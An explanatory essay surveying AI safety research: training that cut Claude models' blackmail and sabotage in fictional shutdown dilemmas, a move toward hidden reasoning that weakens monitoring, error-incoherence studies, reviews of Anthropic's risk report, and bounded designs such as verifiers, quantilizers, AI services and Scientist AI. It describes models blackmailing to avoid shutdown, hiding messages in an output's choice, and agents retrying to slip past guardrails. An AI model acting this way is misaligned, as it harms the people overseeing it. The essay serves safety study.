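Generalization can also work in developers' favor. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe attempts to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. The researchers tried several kinds of extra training:

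| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, but Claude also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

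In the last row, the user has to act and Claude only gives advice, so these examples are much less like the test. They were as effective as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

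Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but, unlike training on the advice examples, did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Anthropic had trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on these test-like dilemmas. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A forecast of its behavior in those situations based on its blackmail rate would have been too optimistic.

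Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising, including how well the advice worked. They did expect documents about the constitution to help, because learning ethical principles had helped. In a separate experiment, a large set of such documents, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. So researchers can sometimes predict the direction of an effect from earlier experiments, but they still have to measure its size.

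Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, gave a less encouraging summary. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show only that some carefully chosen training generalizes well on older models and fictional dilemmas.

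Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Developers have used written reasoning to catch bad intentions before a model acts on them, and that method will work less well if more of the reasoning stays hidden. The team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

### Systematic and scattered errors

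How well anyone can predict a model's failures also depends on whether they follow a pattern. If a model makes the same mistake every time, a person who has seen it once can expect it again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true of language models. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

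error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence. Suppose the right answer to a question is 0:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
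| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| −2 or 2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software problems and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still much more incoherent, though about as accurate.

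Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were at least as incoherent as the smaller ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

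Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, individual failures would be harder to predict but easier to correct. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. But averaging is impossible once an agent has sent an email or deleted a database.

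Several critics objected to the conclusion. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, says that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. This is a serious problem for the forecast about goals. If a chess engine chose at random among several winning moves, its moves would vary widely but it would win every game. An AI that pursued a harmful goal by a different route each time could seem just as inconsistent, unless researchers measured its results.

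The measure also depends on how capable a model is. For software problems, the researchers scored each attempt by which automated tests its code passed. If a model passes a test with probability q, its error on that test is 1 − q. Of this, (1 − q)² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance, so the error-incoherence is q. A model that improves from passing half the time to passing 90 percent of the time becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though its results have become more consistent. This makes comparisons between weaker and stronger models hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why longer attempts at the same problem were more incoherent, since longer and shorter attempts had similar scores.

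*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models would also fit the results. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the central finding but says the single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they measured bias only on tasks with a clear right answer, where they believe the training goal matched the intended one. They expect bias to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The experiments therefore give some reason to expect scattered mistakes on long, hard tasks, but they are weak evidence that a model won't systematically pursue a goal that its training rewarded by accident.

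### A low-risk verdict that rests on limited abilities

Developers have to decide whether to use and release models before researchers settle these questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low as of July 15. It argued in part that the models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment across all situations would probably have been discovered, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

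In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

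The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but did neither.

An argument from limited capabilities requires knowing only what a model could not achieve, not what it would try to do. But evaluators have to infer a language model's limits from tests, and those limits change with each new model, whereas a chess program's limits come from its design. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies may appear suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

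Progress is fast and hard to measure, which weakens the argument. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that the abilities relevant to such research are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2, which is newer than any model covered by METR's October verdict.

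## Proposals for general-purpose systems with guaranteed limits

An argument that relies on an AI's limited abilities, like the one METR accepted for Anthropic's July models, can stop being valid with the next release. Some researchers have proposed designs whose limits would hold even if the AI became far more capable. Each design gives up some performance in return.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A safety filter can protect a drone because engineers know how the drone moves and can define a crash exactly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose doing the same for AI systems in general. Their design has three components:

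- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier uses the world model to check the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The AI's outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them. As with a Simplex filter, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI can be a huge network that nobody understands. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the world model to be easier to understand than the AI, much as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

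One proposed example is an AI that designs DNA sequences. The world model would relate molecules to disease, and the verifier would approve a sequence only if the risk of harmful use was below a set limit.

Specifications are harder to write for a general-purpose model. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could specify something measurable instead, but a capable system might find outputs that satisfy the measure and still do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, however, that specifying a whole system's behavior can be easier than specifying its parts. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like on camera.

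The verifier will also reject some harmless outputs. Franco and Gershenson's theorem about AI agents implies that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. A finite blacklist can't even block all the dangerous ones, because there are infinitely many.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had not proved that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50 to 40 percent.

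Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is never wrong. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Julian and Kochenderfer used the same idea when they overestimated the set of states that two aircraft could reach. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat human behavior similarly, allowing for a range of things a person might do and requiring the AI's action to be safe for all of them.

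Guaranteeing safety in a wider range of situations leaves fewer actions that anyone can prove safe. If a self-driving car had to be safe whatever nearby pedestrians did, including jumping in front of it, it could hardly drive through a town.

Dickson and Ammann disagree most concretely about DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann replies that a verifier could check whether any protein of the virus can help it enter a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone, so nobody needs to simulate a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that the full scheme is too hard at present.

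Ammann's test illustrates how a narrower question can be easier to answer. But it applies only to infection by viruses, and Dickson points out that someone could also do harm by inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a machine that refuses to make anything on a fixed list of known pathogens. This is more practical, but it would not stop anyone from making a new pathogen.

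Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if its complicated plans worked reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This argument is weaker because an agent can correct its mistakes as it goes and needs only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every path to disaster. The agent's own model of the world might also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

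The proponents' best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs states them in writing so that others can challenge them. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, software-testing specialist Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the design only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

### How model errors add up

Agustín Martínez Suñé objects to Dickson's claim that the approach depends on a failure rate of zero. The specification can itself allow a small probability of harm, and the final guarantee can include doubts about the world model. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. If the verifier proves that a plan is safe according to the model, then the plan will be safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

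(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 per hour, the chance of avoiding failure is 99.8 percent over a day but only 42 percent over a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup system if the two diverged.

Short approval periods reduce the risk only if each renewal uses new observations to correct the model. Otherwise, approving the same system on 365 consecutive days, with the same ε, guarantees only a 42 percent probability of safety for the year. Engineers also have to estimate ε from experience, since no proof can supply it.

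### Where the guarantee would apply

Ammann concedes that the approach isn't promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. It is better suited to electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on near-future AI when they discuss importance.

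That criticism is fair if the proposal is meant to bound a general-purpose model. A proof that a model's instructions will keep a power grid stable doesn't limit what the same model does when someone asks it to write emails. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together cover a lot, and that secure infrastructure would be harder for a rogue AI to attack. This could reduce the damage an unbounded AI does, but it wouldn't limit the AI itself.

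An approved answer could still contain a hidden message. If an AI can choose among 1,024 equally acceptable plans, its choice can convey ten bits of information to another program or person. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that only one answer meets the specification. The AI could then give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Since most practical problems have many acceptable answers, Ammann also suggests a looser requirement that limits how many bits the AI's choice can convey.

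### What exists in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million program at ARIA, a British government research agency. The program began in mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in physical systems, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a verifier, or "gatekeeper".

That plan has changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency canceled a project to train specialized AI for the program because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become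 less likely.

The program now focuses on software for writing and checking formal models, and on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. An earlier project interviewed more than 80 people in the drug industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

In a program run by DARPA, an American defense research agency, verified software had already withstood expert attacks on the real vehicles that ran it, including a crewed helicopter. Verifying software at the time took a great deal of skilled labor, which AI can now reduce. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that an AI agent from the company Harmonic fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic with large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original.

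These achievements mostly concern programs, whose rules people wrote and know exactly. They provide little evidence about the hardest part of the 2024 proposal, modeling the world outside the computer.

If the proposal worked, it would bound the AI's behavior, but it wouldn't let us predict the AI's outputs or how useful they would be. The system couldn't take any safe action that nobody can prove safe, and it would have to wait for the verifier. These restrictions might matter little for managing a power grid, but they would make open-ended conversation impossible.

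### Quantilizers

A different approach avoids having to define harm. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed it in 2016 under the name quantilizer. It starts with a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the plans that a careful employee might write. It works as follows:

1. Score every action by how well it is expected to do the task.
2. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the trusted distribution.
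3. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the employee. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest score.

Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. The kept actions originally had a total probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. The other actions get a probability of zero. If several actions tie at the cutoff, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to p, so none of them exceeds the limit. For every action, then,

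Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the expected cost of an action, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of, which is the main advantage over a written specification.

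To apply this to disasters, let c(a) be the probability that the action causes one. If the employee's plans cause a disaster once in a million times and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's rate is at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand. The rate is this high only if all the disastrous plans are in the top 1 percent. If disasters had nothing to do with the score, it would stay at one in a million. But reckless plans may well score highly, so a designer should not count on that.

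A smaller q improves performance but weakens the bound. Suppose the scores of the employee's plans follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

| q | Average score | Disaster rate at most |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 67.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 76.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 83.7 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 99.5 | no limit |

Each tenfold cut in q raises the permitted disaster rate tenfold but improves the score by less than the previous cut did.

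Developers can get a similar effect by asking a language model for 100 answers and keeping the best one. The answer they keep is one of the 100, so it is at most 100 times as likely to be disastrous as a single answer would be.

### How good could a quantilizer be?

A quantilizer can be somewhat superhuman. If the trusted distribution comes from the best people in a field, choosing from their top 1 percent of plans gives better results than they usually achieve. But the quantilizer is still very unlikely to choose plans that people would almost never produce. If an amateur chess player finds an engine's move 40 percent of the time, the chance of matching the engine for 50 moves in a row is 0.4⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer that imitates amateurs would need a q about that small to play like the engine, which would make the bound too loose to be useful.

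The bound also assumes that the trusted distribution's disaster rate really is one in a million, and rates that low are hard to measure. Random choice alone does not provide safety. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyzes quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally likely. If a large share of those options are dangerous, a bound of 1/q times their average harm gives little assurance of safety.

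Quantilizing can also help when the scores are unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that sees false rewards in some states, called corrupt states. A maximizer would go to the state with the highest observed reward, which could easily be corrupt. The quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward above a threshold. If 20 percent of states pass the threshold and at most 1 percent of all states are corrupt, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most 5 percent. The protection disappears if there are enough corrupt states to fill the whole group above the threshold.

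### Chains of quantilized actions

The bound weakens quickly when a system quantilizes one action after another. If each action has at most a one in ten thousand chance of disaster, the total risk could be nearly 10 percent over 1,000 actions. Over 10,000 actions, the individual limits add up to 1, so they no longer guarantee any safety. Even this calculation assumes that the employee would be equally safe in the unfamiliar situations that earlier actions create.

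The problem is worse when a disaster takes several steps. For example, a disaster might require three unusual actions in a row, such as copying a password, switching off a log and transferring money. If the employee would take each with a probability of 1 in 100, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make each action 100 times as likely, which could make all three certain. Over n steps, it can multiply the original risk by at most (1/q)ⁿ.

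A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once, over complete plans, which keeps the factor at 1/q however many steps the plan has, but this yields much less improvement than quantilizing at each step. If a plan has ten independent steps, choosing from the top 1 percent of plans is about as selective as choosing from the top 63 percent at each step, since 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. With 100 steps, it is like choosing from the top 95 percent at each step.

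A quantilizer therefore provides a bound for a single decision or a complete plan, but it does not produce the long sequences of excellent moves that make chess and Go engines superhuman. Its exact outputs remain unpredictable because it chooses at random.

### AI services

A chess program is easy to contain because it can only output moves. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) imagines advanced AI as a large collection of systems that are limited in a similar way. Each would provide a service, which LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as delivering bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superhuman translator would qualify, even if it needed detailed knowledge of history and engineering, but an agent that pursued an open-ended goal indefinitely would not.

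In Drexler's view, the collection of services has general intelligence as a whole, although no single service needs to. It can produce agents, but progress does not require them. Drexler's later essay *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* includes AI research among the services.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* agrees with much of this but argues that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. According to the essay, the report gave the impression that developers would train a separate system from scratch for each task. Services that use the same underlying model may share its weaknesses, and a service is less useful for checking another's work if both make the same mistakes. The underlying model has abilities far beyond those of any one service, so the limits have to come from the software around it.

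### Bounded parts in an unbounded whole

Limits on each part of a system don't necessarily limit the whole system. Suppose a purchasing service can spend at most $100 per job. A coordinating program that sends it 10,000 jobs can spend a million dollars without breaking the rule. Similarly, a DNA supplier that checks each order separately might approve several harmless fragments that a customer can join into a dangerous sequence.

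Time limits can fail in the same way. Hatfield-Dodds notes that someone can ask an AI tool for the best action, written as commands for a robot. If a short program carries out the commands, reports the result and asks again, the tool and the program together form an agent that may never stop.

A collection can still be bounded if the limit applies to the total. If the purchasing services cannot borrow and all draw on one account containing $1,000, they cannot spend more than $1,000 in total, however they are connected. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a more general version, in which engineers divide a safety requirement into smaller requirements for the components and prove that these together guarantee the original one when the components interact. This requires knowing all the connections, so it doesn't work if users can add their own programs afterward, as they usually can with a general-purpose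 model.

Where the limits hold, a service's results are easier to predict because a narrow task is easier to test, and its behavior is easier to bound because its outputs are restricted. But people would have to divide up large projects, pass work between services and decide what to do next. This is slow, and problems that nobody knows how to divide would be especially difficult.

### The pressure to build agents

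Avoiding that lost time is also the main economic reason to build agents. A company that wants a product designed, tested and advertised would rather give the whole job to one system than coordinate dozens. Developers who refuse to sell such a system may lose customers to those who don't. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues observe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the leading companies are increasingly focused on agents that can do almost anything a person can.

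Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that conventional, verifiable software can replace machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that costs will fall, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools for each new AI system. Lower costs may make guarantees more attractive where customers already demand them, as in aviation, but would do less to discourage companies from selling agents for work where customers do not ask for them.

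### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without trying to change it and would have no goals of its own to pursue there. One component would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty.

The Scientist AI could speed up research by suggesting explanations to human scientists. It could also act as a guardrail for agents, which partly answers the objection that companies will build agents anyway. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and a simple program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

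Suppose two theories fit the evidence about a new chemical process. The first has a probability of 90 percent and implies a 0.1 percent chance of an explosion. The second has a probability of 10 percent and implies a 20 percent chance. A system that considered only the likelier theory would report a risk of 0.1 percent. Averaging over both gives

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2 percent. A more cautious guardrail could use the worst plausible theory and report 20 percent, but it would then block many more safe actions.

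In principle, this could predict another system's failures and provide a bound if the estimates are reliable. Reliable estimates would be hard to achieve because the Scientist AI would itself be a trained network. Dalrymple and colleagues note that exact calculation over all theories is usually infeasible, so a network would have to approximate it. More computing power should reduce the error, but some would remain in any real system.

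An agent could also exploit that error by trying repeatedly, because even a rare mistake becomes likely over enough attempts. Limiting the number of attempts would help, but it would also stop some agents that really were looking for a safer plan.

A Scientist AI used without agents could not carry out its own suggestions. People would have to run the experiments, write the emails and operate the machines. This is a safeguard as long as those people understand what they are doing, but someone in a hurry could connect its answers to a robot with the same short loop that turns any other tool into an agent.
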